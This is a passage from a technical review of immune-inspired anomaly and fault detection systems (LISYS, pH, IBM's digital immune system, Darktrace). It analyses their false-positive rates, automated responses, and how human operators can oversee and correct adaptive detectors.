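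Mange and colleagues report that the program classified 99.67% of the sensors correctly. They measured this on the competition's training data, and the official results were not yet available. They had also used the failure recordings to choose the two numbers. The detectors avoided every point in the normal recordings by design, so those recordings should have produced no false alarms. The score is therefore almost no evidence of the false positive rate on new data. The paper does not give that rate or the share of faults detected.

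Accuracy per sensor can mislead in the same way as accuracy per connection. If one of 20 sensors fails in a recording, a program that never reports a fault still classifies 95% of them correctly.

The researchers acknowledged that the system was fairly steady and that many of its faults were easier to detect than those of ground vehicles, their main interest. Their first number depends on this steadiness. If an operator switched on a large load after the first 20 seconds, healthy sensors might settle at new values and look faulty. If a sensor was already wrong at the start, its baseline would include the error, so a constant error might go unnoticed.

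### Aircraft, sensor networks and robot swarms

Gupta and Dasgupta describe aircraft fault detection as a notable early use of negative selection on numerical data. A 2004 study by Dasgupta, KrishnaKumar and colleagues used measurements of an aircraft's rotation from a flight simulator with a pilot at the controls. Mario Perhinschi's group later developed the approach further, also using a flight simulator. A simulator lets researchers introduce failures that would be dangerous in the air, such as a damaged control surface, which changes how the aircraft responds to the same command. But aircraft have many normal states, so the normal data have to cover many combinations of speed, altitude, load and manoeuvre, and an omitted combination may cause a false alarm.

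Gupta and Dasgupta cite 22 works on industrial uses, but the only comparative result they give is that one version of negative selection outperformed others. That result does not show how the method compares with ordinary fault detectors.

In a wireless sensor network, small battery-powered devices measure their surroundings and send the readings by radio. An unusual reading may come from a broken device or from a real event, such as a fire. A detector that uses only the reading cannot tell a fault from an event. Signals from the device itself, such as a falling supply voltage, could help, which makes danger theory attractive for this task.

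*A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* classifies 24 immune-inspired detectors, ten of which diagnose faults. Five of the ten combine negative and clonal selection, and the other five use danger theory. The review lists none of the danger-theory systems as able to learn, and it lists seven of the ten as centralised, despite the immune system's appeal as a distributed model. A central program can compare devices, but it may lose contact with the failing device it needs to diagnose.

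Danny Tarapore and colleagues studied robot swarms, in which normal behaviour can change during operation. If robots that have been gathering start to spread out, a fixed record of self would make the whole swarm look faulty. In their approach, the robots compare the behaviour of those around them, tolerate what is common and report what is rare. The swarm can therefore change its task without setting off an alarm. However, the robots would miss a fault that affected most of the swarm, and they might report a healthy robot that had a special task. Tarapore and colleagues first tested the approach on simulated robots.

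### Simulation, laboratory and field

Much of the evidence comes from simulated or artificial data. The KDD records contain artificial traffic, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) classifies the normal traffic in both UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT as emulated. The early aircraft and swarm tests used simulators. The NASA data come from a physical electrical system, which makes them better evidence in one respect, but its operators ran it under controlled conditions with known faults. The LISYS studies came closest to field conditions, but their published results are from replaying recorded traffic, not live monitoring.

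None of the studies of network traffic or machine faults described above includes a field trial, which would have to run a detector on a working system for months and record every alarm and every missed fault or attack. None reports a system in routine use either, though such systems may still exist, since companies often do not publish how their products work.

Bala, El Bhiri, Bahnasse and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *A Comparative Analysis of Immunity-Inspired Cybersecurity Approaches*, a review of 17 works published between 1994 and 2025. The most common limitation, found in 11 of the 17, was a lack of real-world deployment. This proportion is only a rough guide, because the reviewers picked about one representative work a year and included several general essays that were not intended to produce a detector. They recommended running immune-based detectors alongside existing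 security systems in working companies, which would allow a direct comparison on the same traffic.

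## Automated response and the cost of false positives

In most of the tests described so far, the detector only reported what it found, so a false positive wasted a little of an operator's time. An automated response is an action the system takes on a detection without waiting for a person, such as cutting a connection or stopping a program. A false positive then directly harms someone who has done nothing wrong, much as the immune system damages healthy tissue in autoimmune disease.

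Hofmeyr and Forrest concentrated on detection and left response out of LISYS. They called automated response "a tricky issue" because a wrong response can interfere with legitimate work and deny people service. But they sketched a response LISYS might use, in which a computer that sent anomalous packets would lose access to the services concerned, as if every machine on the network had its own adaptive firewall.

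Each detector would carry a few extra bits that specified the response. The idea comes from antibodies, which are Y-shaped molecules. The arms bind to the target, and the tail determines which other parts of the immune system act on it. A B cell can produce antibodies with the same arms but different tails, so the body can attack one target in several ways.

To limit wrongful responses, Hofmeyr and Forrest hoped to replace the operator's confirmation with signs of damage. These would come from a second detector inside each computer and from the network's performance, which drops during a denial-of-service attack. LISYS would then block an unfamiliar connection only if it also detected such signs. This approach is close to danger theory and shares its risk of attributing the damage to whatever happens to be active at the time. The response also starts only after some harm has begun, and an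 intruder who quietly copies files may cause no measurable damage. If a wrongful block slows the network, the system may treat the slowdown as confirmation and block more connections.

### How many responses would be wrong

In its main test, LISYS averaged 1.76 false positives a day among about 25,000 daily connections, or one for every 14,200. If it had cut the connection each time, it would have wrongly blocked about 640 connections a year. An operator could probably find and reverse two a day. At the same rate, on a network with 100 million connections a day, it would wrongly block about 7,000 daily, too many for anyone to review by hand.

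The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common attacks are. Let *a* be the fraction of connections that are hostile, *d* the fraction of these that the system reports, and *f* the fraction of normal connections that it reports by mistake. The genuine share is then

*ad* / [*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

Suppose that one connection in 100,000 is hostile and the system reports 80% of them. On a network with 25,000 connections a day, 400 days bring 10 million connections, including 100 hostile ones. The system reports 80 of these and raises 704 false alarms, so only 80 of its 784 alarms, about 10%, are genuine. Other attack rates give these results:

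| Hostile connections | On a network with 25,000 connections a day | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 a day | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 every two days | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every four days | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 40 days | 1% |

The calculation treats every hostile connection as a separate attack, although a real attack often involves many connections. Counting whole intrusions gives a similar result. On a network like New Mexico's, LISYS would raise about 88 false alarms in 50 days. If the network suffered seven intrusions in that time and each raised one alarm, about 7% of the alarms would be genuine.

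If one connection in 100,000 is hostile, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are genuine only from 10% to 12%, while cutting false positives by 90% instead increases it to 53%. At the false positive rate of about 2.4% implied by Mahmood and Ibrahim's figures, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be genuine.

Most anomalies are harmless, but they can still be useful as training data. In 2025 the security company Sophos described using anomaly detection to find unusual command lines, which a language model then labelled. This produced a varied collection of harmless commands, and training a classifier on them significantly reduced its false positives. The method did not depend on finding malicious commands.

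Whether blocking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each error does. With 704 wrongful blocks for every 80 justified ones, stopping an attack has to prevent at least 8.8 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. That is plausible if the attack would disable a whole company and the block interrupts one person's work for a minute, but much less so if the attack is a port scan and the block cuts a hospital ward off from its patient records. A designer can improve the balance by reducing the number of errors or the harm each one does.

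### pH: slowing a program down

The New Mexico group tried the second approach in a program called pH, short for "process homeostasis". Homeostasis is the way a living body keeps its internal conditions stable through many small corrections. Somayaji and Forrest wrote in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (2000) that commercial products could already end connections, kill programs and block whole networks. But the risk of a wrong response was too high for these responses to be widely used.

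The designers of pH did not expect better detection to eliminate false positives, because normal behaviour keeps changing. Whether an action such as editing a configuration file is legitimate can also depend on whether an administrator or an intruder performs it. They therefore designed pH on the assumption that false positives would continue.

pH is a modification of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and monitors the system calls of every running program. The group's earlier monitor stored short sequences of calls, while pH stores pairs. Each pair consists of the current call and one of the five calls before it, together with the distance between them. Pairs are very quick to check, because a fixed table of 200 by 200 bytes can record every possible combination of about 200 system calls.

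Pairs are also slightly more permissive than sequences. With a window of three calls, the earlier normal run *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap* contains eight distinct pairs, four of neighbouring calls and four of calls two places apart. If *mmap* replaces the second *read*, the new call is anomalous because *open* has never come directly before *mmap*. The final *mmap* passes because both of its pairs have occurred before. The sequence method would have reported both calls.

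A call is anomalous if any of its pairs is missing from the program's table. pH counts the anomalous calls among the program's last 128 and delays every call, normal or not, while this count is above zero:

delay = 2^count × delay factor

In the tests the delay factor was 4 and the unit was a hundredth of a second, which gives these delays:

| Anomalous calls among the last 128 | Delay before each call | Total over 128 calls |
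|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 12 | 2.7 minutes | 5.8 hours |

The count reflects the observation that attacks produce anomalies in clusters. An isolated unfamiliar call causes a short slowdown that ends after another 128 calls.

pH has a second response, which is to refuse a program's requests to start another program. Without it, an intruder could escape the count. When a program hands over to another, pH starts judging the process by the new program's table, in which the intruder's next actions may look normal.

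pH learns what is normal for each program by keeping two tables, one for detection and one that continues to collect new pairs. It copies the second over the first when the program has gone long enough without producing a new pair, when the user orders it, or when the program's total number of anomalies passes a limit. If more than 12 of the last 128 calls are anomalous, pH empties the collecting table so that it does not learn an attack as normal.

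### What pH stopped and what it slowed

Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a computer. Two used a version of the remote-login program SSH that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. One was a backdoor with a secret password, and the other was a buffer overflow, which overfills part of a program's memory to make the program run the attacker's code. The third used the mail program sendmail to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel.

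| Attack | Anomalous calls | With delays only | With refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH backdoor | 5, in two processes | Intruder logs in, on a slow connection | Stopped |
| SSH buffer overflow | 4 | Intruder gets control, but slowly | Stopped |
| Sendmail and kernel flaw | 47 in one process | Stopped by delays of at least two hours | No effect |

Neither response stopped all three attacks. Refusals worked against the first two because both relied on SSH to start a command shell for the intruder. The sendmail attack instead created a file that would open a privileged shell later, so pH had nothing to refuse.

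In the buffer overflow, the delay was more effective than the formula predicts, but only by accident. The intruder's shell inherited a delay of 0.64 seconds per call. The shell's behavior varied too much for pH to settle on a table for it, so pH never updated the count and the delay became permanent. A legitimate user's shell could be slowed permanently in the same way.

Three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate. The researchers also generated the record of normal SSH behavior themselves, by logging in several ways, both successfully and unsuccessfully. Behavior on a busy server would probably vary more.

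With the responses switched off, monitoring alone increased the time for the simplest system call from 1.2 to 5.9 microseconds, and the time to start a program through the shell from 9.4 to 18.2 milliseconds. Whole tasks slowed down less, because programs spend most of their time on things other than system calls. Compiling the Linux kernel took 727 seconds instead of 702, and listing all the files on the disk took about 10% longer. The frame rate of the computer game *Quake 2* did not change noticeably.

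The main drawback was that pH slowed legitimate programs. Somayaji and Forrest installed pH on their own computers and found that it often delayed asclock, which displays a clock, and wmapm, which monitors the battery. These programs make many nearly identical system calls, so pH soon treated its record of their normal behaviour as complete. When the user moved a window or switched desktops, the programs behaved in a new way and pH slowed them down. They ran normally after a few days, but only after the user had repeatedly told pH to tolerate them.

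The X server, which controls the display, caused more serious trouble. A delay could freeze the user's whole session, and a delay while the server was starting or shutting down could leave the video hardware in an inconsistent state. Starting and stopping the server a few times beforehand prevented most of these problems, because pH learned the calls involved.

Large programs such as the Netscape browser and the Emacs editor behaved in such varied ways that pH did not settle on a table for them. It therefore never delayed them and gave them no protection. pH worked best on login, mail and scheduling programs, which produced few anomalies after a day or two of learning.

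These errors all arose because pH measured its training on a program by the number of system calls the program had made. A clock program can make a huge number of calls while using few of its functions. Somayaji and Forrest suggested also considering elapsed time, and perhaps the program's size and how often people had run it.

### Why a delay does less harm than a kill

If the system kills a program, its unsaved work and open connections are lost, and restarting it does not bring them back. This loss is the same whether the evidence was one unfamiliar call or fifty, whereas with pH the harm depends on the strength of the evidence. One unfamiliar call delays the program by about ten seconds in total, spread over the next 128 calls, and the program then continues where it was. A user who recognises the mistake sooner can cancel the delay with a command. This is similar to how the body tolerates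 its own errors by keeping each action small.

Somayaji and Forrest pointed out that slowing a program also gives pH time for analysis that would take too much computation to run on every system call. A person can also use the time to investigate, provided that someone notices the delay before it does harm.

However, an exponential delay is mild only at first. Four anomalies delay a program by a minute or two, but twelve delay it for most of a working day. Long before that, other programs may time out and close their connections to it, which amounts to killing it. A delay also can't be usefully reversed for a task that depends on timing, such as controlling a machine or drawing the screen. The researchers suggested automatically killing any program delayed for a long time, for example 30 minutes. This would deal with a patient intruder, but it would also kill legitimate programs that false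 positives had delayed that long.

Mild responses can also fail to stop real attacks. The SSH backdoor caused so few anomalies that delays alone did not keep the intruder from logging in. An attacker can also turn the response against the user. Somayaji and Forrest acknowledged that someone could provoke unusual but harmless behaviour in a program so that pH would slow it down. A graded response makes this attack less damaging than killing the program would, but does not prevent it.

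### IBM's digital immune system

Jeffrey Kephart and his colleagues at IBM developed a system that automatically produced a cure for each new virus and distributed it to the affected computers. In *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (1995), Kephart reported that IBM's commercial product already included a neural-network virus detector, but their immune system was still a prototype.

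*Blueprint for a computer immune system* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) described a design that could remove viruses without human involvement. The group argued that defenders can eliminate a virus only if they remove it faster than it spreads. Human experts could keep up while viruses travelled on diskettes and took months to spread around the world, but not once viruses could send themselves over the internet.

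One of its detectors avoids a common cause of false positives, legitimate program updates. When the user installs the software, it stores a "fingerprint" of each program, which takes up less than 100 bytes and includes the program's size and several checksums. If the program later changes, the software tries to rebuild the original from the changed file. This usually works after an infection, because a virus needs its host to keep running normally and so preserves the host's code. It fails after a legitimate update, which replaces much of the old code. The software therefore reports a virus only if the rebuilt program matches the stored checksums.

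An update is nonself, but it does not set off this test, because the test looks for a kind of change that viruses make but other software rarely makes. Kephart and colleagues reported that in the laboratory the test caught more than 99% of viruses that do not overwrite their hosts. They knew of no confirmed false positives since its release in 1994. The test works only on programs that the antivirus software examined before infection.

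The computer then sends a sample of the suspected virus through the company's administrator to IBM, where the system runs it in isolation with decoy programs for the virus to infect. By comparing infected decoys with clean ones, the system works out how the virus attaches itself, how to remove it, and which parts of its code stay the same from copy to copy. It then selects a signature of about 16 to 24 bytes from those constant parts.

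A poor signature would also match uninfected programs. The system uses a collection of about 20,000 such programs to estimate how likely each candidate is to occur in ordinary software, then picks the least likely one. Like negative selection, this method rejects patterns that fit self, but its candidates come from the virus instead of a random generator. Kephart and colleagues admitted that the probabilities were poor as absolute estimates, but found that they ranked the candidates well.

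Before release, the system checks that the signature matches every sample of the virus and none of the uninfected programs. It also checks that the removal procedure restores each infected decoy to a working equivalent of the original. The customer's software confirms the exact identity of the virus before removing anything, and the user can decline the repair. The analysis took less than two minutes for most viruses and about five minutes for those embedded in documents.

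Careful checking matters more here than in pH, because a wrong signature goes to every customer, while a wrong delay affects one program on one computer. The tests could not rule out a wrong signature. One that matches none of 20,000 programs might still match software that a company had written for itself, which IBM's collection was unlikely to include. The evidence on repairs is also incomplete, because Kephart and colleagues described botched repairs by their own product as very rare but gave no figure. They reported that a competing product botched 10% of its repairs.

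Symantec brought IBM's work to market. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System* (1999), the company combined IBM's automated virus analysis with its own anti-virus software and Intel's management technology. The name "Digital Immune System" described the overall design. The system's components were checksums, pattern matching and statistics on byte sequences, and it had no populations of detectors like those in LISYS.

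### Products sold as immune systems

The British security company Darktrace, founded in 2013, uses the metaphor more heavily. Its main product was called the Enterprise Immune System. Darktrace's *Glimpsing inside the Trojan horse* describes its software as "modelled after the human immune system", with an evolving sense of "self". The software learns a "pattern of life" for every user and device and looks for departures from it.

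Darktrace's white paper *Machine Learning* (2016) describes software that uses statistical methods. The software combines many weak signs of trouble in a Bayesian framework, which updates the probability that a device is compromised as evidence arrives. It clusters similar devices in several ways so that it can judge each device against its peers. It also analyses the network's connections with methods similar to Google's PageRank, and uses the lasso, which simplifies a model by setting most of its weights to zero. None of these methods is negative selection, clonal selection or a dendritic cell algorithm.

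Other documents support this. A Darktrace data sheet lists four "mathematical engines", three of which model individual people, their devices and the enterprise as a whole, and highlights recursive Bayesian estimation. Information Age's *Darktrace applies Bayesian theory to cyber security* quotes a co-founder, Steve Huxter, who traced his interest to Cambridge research on the same technique. The product shares its aim with artificial immune systems, but the published descriptions suggest it uses other algorithms. We can therefore infer very little about how well the product works from evidence about LISYS or V-detector, and its commercial success is not evidence for immune algorithms.

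Darktrace also sells an automated response called Antigena. Darktrace (2018) calls it a "digital antibody" that takes "surgical action" against attacks in progress, and reports more than 7,000 deployments of the platform as a whole. The company justifies automation by arguing that some attacks move too fast for a person to stop.

Darktrace describes the response as limited. In another white paper, the company explains that Antigena enforces the normal pattern of life of the infected device or compromised user rather than imposing a broad quarantine. If a laptop that normally uses a mail server and one file server suddenly started copying data to an unfamiliar machine, this kind of response would block the copying but leave access to mail and the usual files alone.

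This should make a false positive less harmful than it would be under a quarantine, because routine work continues. But the errors will fall on people with a good reason to do something new, such as an engineer who restores a backup to a spare machine during an emergency. A wrongful block may do the most harm then, even if it is narrow.

The 2016 white paper also claims that ranking alerts by degree of threat removes "the problem of numerous false positives" found in rule-based systems. Ranking helps a person who works down the list until time runs out. But an automated response needs a cut-off score, and any legitimate activity that scores above it will also trigger the response. According to Ingenia's *Darktrace, an immune system for computers*, the software gives each suspicious event a percentage likelihood of being a genuine threat. If these percentages are accurate, nine in ten events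 scored at 90% will be attacks, so the score already accounts for how rare attacks are. An outside tester could check the percentages against the results of investigations.

The vendor's own documents cannot establish how often Antigena acts wrongly, and independent testing of commercial security products in general has been patchy. Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) noted a lack of scientific testing of malware detectors, especially those claimed to recognise new malicious files by machine learning. They evaluated four prominent products, but their results do not apply to Antigena, because a product that classifies files makes different mistakes from one that restricts network activity.

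*How to test for 'false positives'*, by the security-testing company SE Labs, argues that a test should also measure whether a product blocks legitimate activity, since a product could block every threat by blocking every program. It adds that some false positives are more serious than others. For an automated response, a tester would need to record how many legitimate activities the product interrupted, for how long, and how much harm this caused. The test would also have to run for weeks on a working network, because a product that enforces normal behaviour makes most of its mistakes when people change what they do.

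## Human control of a detector that keeps changing

When an automated response goes wrong, someone has to find the detector responsible, correct it and perhaps switch the system off. The natural immune system allows none of this. Hofmeyr and Forrest praised it partly because "there is no way of imposing outside control". Because it has no command centre, an infection cannot take control of it, but the people who run an artificial version may be unable to control it either.

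### What decentralisation gives and takes away

Many network monitors of the 1990s sent their data to one machine or up a hierarchy of machines, so an intruder could disable the whole system by taking down the machine at the top. LISYS has no such machine because its 50 nodes detect independently. If five fail, the network loses about a tenth of its detectors. Hofmeyr found that no node's representation contributed much more than the others', so it matters little which five fail.

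Somayaji and colleagues sketched a similar design for a single computer, in which short-lived "lymphocyte" processes would monitor the other processes and slow, suspend or kill any that behaved abnormally. Because the lymphocytes would constantly replace one another, the system would have no fixed location or controlling program for an attacker to target or an administrator to find.

Suppose a company will move its mail server to a new address tomorrow. The administrator knows that the new connections are legitimate, but LISYS has no place to record this. No node keeps an editable list of normal connections, and each node encodes connections in its own way, so one connection becomes 50 different strings. The administrator could write a program that visits every node and deletes the matching detectors, but LISYS is designed to work without such central control. If the detectors aren't deleted,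 they will raise false alarms until they die.

LISYS is easy to stop because it stays on known machines and only sends emails. Detectors that copy themselves would be harder to stop. Hofmeyr proposed using them against worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. A detector that recognised a worm would send copies of itself ahead of the worm across the network, and the copies would act without waiting for human confirmation. He acknowledged that these detectors would essentially be worms themselves and could become a threat if corrupted. His safeguard was to have detectors check one another on arrival, which works only if a corrupted detector looks different from a sound one. Nobody in the group had built this system.

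### What can stay central

Detection can remain local even if training is centralized. Hofmeyr considered generating all detectors at one location from a stored record of self, as the thymus does, but raised three objections to it. An intruder who compromised that location would disable the system, the record might be too large for one machine, and the nodes would have to contact that location whenever they needed new detectors.

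The second objection does not apply to LISYS, as Hofmeyr noted. The 3,900 distinct connections in the New Mexico record, at 49 bits each, take up about 24 kilobytes. The first objection covers two cases. If the central machine fails, the existing detectors keep working, and the network runs short of new ones only gradually. If an intruder controls the machine, the damage is worse, because every new detector would ignore any hostile connection the intruder added to the record.

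A central record also supplies information that a node cannot derive from its existing detectors. The node's only information about self is that its valid detectors do not match self. Hofmeyr showed that any new detector guaranteed valid on this evidence alone would match only strings that the old detectors already match. A node without a central record therefore has to learn from live traffic, including any hostile traffic.

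The designers later moved towards central training. Forrest and Hofmeyr (2001), in *Engineering an Immune System*, called purely local training "very inefficient" and suggested storing as many self strings as possible in a single safe location. New detectors would mature faster and be less likely to have learned from hostile traffic. Local training would then deal only with strings missing from that store. The main benefit for human control is that a person can read, correct and back up a list of 3,900 connections. The administrator in the earlier example could add the new mail server to the list.

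*Immune-inspired adaptable error detection for automated teller machines* (de Lemos, Timmis and Ayara, 2007) describes another partly centralised design. Each cash machine learns its own patterns locally, and a network-wide level can pass newly learned errors on to other machines, which the paper compares to vaccination. The operator could check an update at the network level before it spreads, but a bad update that passed the check could affect many machines at once.

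### Learning to accept an intrusion

A system that adapts to new normal behaviour can also adapt to a fault or an intrusion that persists. Tolerization discards a new detector whether the connection it matches is harmless or hostile. If a pattern appears at random λ times a day on average and tolerization lasts *T* days, a new detector for that pattern has this chance of being discarded:

1 − e^(−λ*T*)

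| Average appearances per day | 1 day of tolerization | 4 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 86% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 18% |

With the four-day tolerization period in LISYS's main test, an intrusion that recurs every other day eliminates 86% of the new detectors that could have caught it, while one that recurs every hundred days eliminates only 4%. The 20-day period that Glickman and colleagues used reduces false positives, but it also makes the system tolerate intrusions that recur much less often.

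LISYS has 5,000 detectors, so it can still detect an intrusion after losing 86% of them. By the formula for random strings, each detector has a 0.48% chance of matching a given unfamiliar connection, so about 24 should match it, of which about 18 are mature at any time. If the connection recurs every other day, the number of mature matching detectors eventually falls to two or three. If it recurs twice a day, only about one new matching detector in 3,000 survives tolerization, so the network will usually have no mature detectors that match it. Connections that resemble normal traffic start with fewer matching detectors.

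Detection also depends on the activation threshold. A connection that occurs every other day will hardly ever reach it, but one that suddenly starts to occur twice a day gains about one match a day after decay and reaches it in about ten days. About half of the detectors that were already mature will live that long, so LISYS will probably report the intrusion once. If the operator confirms the alarm, a memory detector preserves the pattern. If nobody confirms it, the detectors that raised the alarm die, and the intrusion eliminates nearly all of their replacements before they mature.

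*Adaptive and Online Health Monitoring System for Autonomous Aircraft*, by Mokhtar, Bayo and colleagues, describes a monitor that can come to treat a persistent fault as normal even faster. It stores a health value for each flight behaviour, such as a combination of altitude, speed and fuel flow. When a behaviour recurs, the monitor replaces the stored value with the average of that value and the new measurement, and reports a problem if the stored value changes by more than a threshold.

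If a fault shifts the measured health by 0.8 and keeps it there, the stored value changes by 0.4 the first time the behaviour recurs, then by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.15, the program would report the fault twice and then stop, although the aircraft would be no healthier. A second component provides a partial safeguard by checking critical parts against operating limits that engineers can take from data sheets. These limits stay the same however long a fault lasts, but they help only if the fault breaches one of them.

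Neither system can distinguish common behaviour from permitted behaviour. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledged their assumption that LISYS can infer security policy by observing behaviour. If staff regularly use a forbidden file-sharing service, LISYS will learn that the service is normal. Adversaries can also adapt to any learned definition of normal. Somayaji and colleagues noted that their design would be vulnerable to "training" by malicious users, for example through a gradual increase in unusual activity.

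Making the system learn more slowly is only a partial solution, because it also slows adaptation to legitimate changes. Hofmeyr tested a sudden change in normal traffic, with match counts that decayed over time. The share of immature detectors peaked at 5% when tolerization lasted one day and at 24% when it lasted 28 days. With the longer period, nearly a quarter of the detectors were therefore out of action a month after the change. But at the end of the test, the system raised 2.1 false positives a day with the longer period, compared with 3.8 with the shorter one.

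### When nobody answers the alarm

In LISYS, only the person who confirms alarms can tell the system that a frequent pattern is hostile. If that operator does not reply within a day, the program deletes the detector, whether the operator rejected the alarm or never saw it.

This default saves the operator work. If the system raises 88 false alarms and seven genuine ones, as in the earlier 50-day example, the operator has to confirm only the seven. The opposite default, which keeps a detector unless the operator rejects its alarm, would require 88 rejections. In Hofmeyr's test, false positives exceeded 1,000 a day after a major change to the network, and nobody could keep up with rejecting that many.

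If an intrusion triggers several correct detectors on a Saturday and nobody reads the alarm emails until Monday, the program will have deleted all of those detectors. Memory detectors are especially vulnerable because they raise an alarm at the first match, and Hofmeyr and Forrest's rules let them die if nobody confirms it. An attacker who repeats an old attack over a holiday can therefore erase the system's record of it. A random replacement has about a 0.5% chance of matching the same connection and needs four days to mature. Unattended alarms could undo the improvement that memory detectors produced in the original test.

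| Situation | Silence deletes the detector | Silence keeps the detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, operator away | The alarms stop after a day | The alarms continue |
| Genuine alarm, operator away | The system loses a correct detector | The detector survives |
| Intruder blocks messages to and from the operator | Correct detectors die after they raise an alarm | Faulty detectors accumulate |
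| Intruder impersonates the operator | Faulty detectors survive | The intruder can delete every detector |

Hofmeyr also preferred the first default because of the last row of this table. He argued that an intruder who impersonated the operator could then only increase the number of false alarms. This overlooks the third row. An intruder can exploit silence without impersonating anyone, because blocking the emails for a day is enough to eliminate the detectors that caught the intrusion. Hofmeyr recognised the danger of blocked messages elsewhere in the thesis, in his plan for automated response.

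The two defaults also differ in how easily the operator can correct a mistake. Under the LISYS rule, if the operator confirms a false alarm, the resulting memory detector will soon raise another false alarm, and the operator can then let the detector die. If the operator ignores a genuine alarm, the detector is lost and may never raise another. Hofmeyr's experiments assumed a perfect operator, so they did not measure the effect of such mistakes.

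The program could suspend a detector after an unanswered alarm, without treating the silence as either confirmation or rejection. The detector would stop sending emails but remain available for review. Suspended detectors would take up little space, since each is only 49 bits long. For memory detectors, which have already caught something once, the program could require an explicit rejection before deleting them, as a later version of Kim and Bentley's system did.

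The choice of default matters more when the system acts on its alarms. In Hofmeyr's plan, each computer would block a suspicious connection once enough other computers had reported it. The computer would lift the block unless a security officer confirmed the alarm within a set time. A user who tried something new but legitimate might have to wait half a day. But an intruder could also wait, and if the officer was away, the block would end and the detectors that had caused it would be gone.

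Voting would prevent a single compromised computer from imposing a block, but it would not protect the officer's messages. Hofmeyr wrote that an intruder who could forge those messages could completely compromise the system. He suggested public-key cryptography so that each computer could verify who had sent a message. The plan therefore decentralises detection but leaves human authority in one place, which needs protection.

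### What a test can establish

Two copies of LISYS with identical settings on identical networks will miss different attacks, because each generates its detectors at random. LISYS detected a probe for remote-login services in 83 of the 120 runs by Glickman and colleagues. A buyer could infer from this that an installation would have about a 69% chance of detecting the probe under similar conditions, but not whether a particular installation would detect it.

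A test result for one installation also goes out of date. If mature detectors live 14 days on average, only about 12% of the ordinary mature detectors present during a test will remain 30 days later. Detectors trained on different traffic will have replaced the rest. A test can therefore estimate how often such systems fail, but it cannot certify one fixed system.

Even that estimate requires many runs. If a system catches an attack in all 30 independent runs, the true chance of a miss could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Showing that this chance is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a miss. The result also applies only to that attack and to traffic like that in the test. A gradual change that trains the system to accept an intrusion might take months to appear, so hundreds of short runs could fail to reveal it.

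Somayaji and colleagues called formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, impractical for a system that keeps changing. They noted that natural immune systems are not "correct" in this sense either, because they have no formal specification and sometimes fail. Their view is a reasonable starting point for a defence that supplements others, but an aircraft or a medical device needs stronger evidence.

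Sites can avoid part of the difficulty by using the complete set of valid string detectors. If they also use the same encoding and record of self, they make identical decisions, so testers could examine one fixed version and repeat the tests after each update to the record. Using the complete set removes the randomness, but an unsupervised update could still teach the system to accept an intrusion.

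Drozda, Bate and Timmis, in *Bio-inspired Error Detection for Complex Systems*, acknowledged a "lack of assurance" that an adaptive system will learn new errors adequately. They proposed following the adaptive check with a fixed one, and applied this to a wireless sensor network, in which each device passes data on to the next. A classifier that uses few resources and keeps learning looks for suspicious behaviour in summary statistics. If it finds any, the fixed check, which uses more resources, monitors the device's radio traffic. It reports an error only if the device exceeds a limit set by the user, which in the tests was 0.5% of packets lost or a delay of 2.6 milliseconds. The results of the fixed check also retrain the adaptive classifier.

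They tested the design in a simulated network of 1,718 devices, some of which dropped or delayed packets, and analysed the 20 busiest. These are the results with statistics collected over 100 seconds, after the first of 30 rounds of learning and after the last:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour that the adaptive classifier called suspicious | 47.7% | 4.5% |
| Errors detected by both stages together | 44.6% | 88.1% |
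| Errors detected by the fixed check alone | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The adaptive first stage was meant to limit how often the fixed check ran, because listening drains the battery. Only 26% of the observations reached the fixed check during the 30 rounds. The fixed check also kept false alarms low. When it ran alone, 3.5% of the errors it reported were false, and with the adaptive stage in front this fell to about 1%.

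The fixed check gives less protection against missed errors. It examines only behaviour that is new to the system or that the adaptive classifier has labelled suspicious. If the classifier learns to accept a fault, the fixed check will not examine it, and nothing will correct the classifier. This explains how the combined system could miss 12% of the errors when the fixed check alone missed almost none. Occasionally sending a random sample of apparently normal behaviour to the fixed check would reveal such mistakes but use some extra energy. The simulations lasted four hours, so they provide little evidence of what the classifier would learn to accept over months.

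There seems to be no published example of a certification authority approving an adaptive immune system for safety-critical use. Mokhtar and colleagues tested their aircraft monitor in the X-Plane flight simulator and noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration has certified the simulator's professional version, but that certification doesn't cover software tested in it. Their design could make approval easier because it leaves the autopilot itself unchanged. An authority could examine the autopilot separately, but it would still have to establish how far the monitor could alter the autopilot's commands.

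### Controls and the evidence for them

A frozen baseline is a set of fixed limits or a copy of the detectors that does not learn. If the baseline reports a pattern that the current system accepts, a person can check whether the system has adapted to a legitimate change or to an intrusion. Checking these reports would be manageable on a network like New Mexico's, where only about 20 unfamiliar normal connections appeared each day. The baseline should run beside the adaptive system instead of replacing it, because a frozen LISYS performed worse than versions that kept learning in tests by Glickman and colleagues.

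A log of updates would show how the system came to accept a pattern. Hofmeyr's plan for automated response included a limited version of this, in which each detector would keep a list of the strings it had matched. A more useful log would also record which connection eliminated each immature detector. Based on LISYS's figures, an intrusion that recurred every other day would eliminate about one otherwise valid detector a day. If the same connection kept appearing in the log but was missing from the approved record of self, someone could investigate.

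Engineers can verify limits on the system's actions even when they cannot verify its detectors, because the limits do not depend on what the detectors have learned. For example, a rule that no block may last more than an hour without confirmation holds for every possible set of detectors. The exponential delays in pH would need a maximum length to give a similar guarantee.

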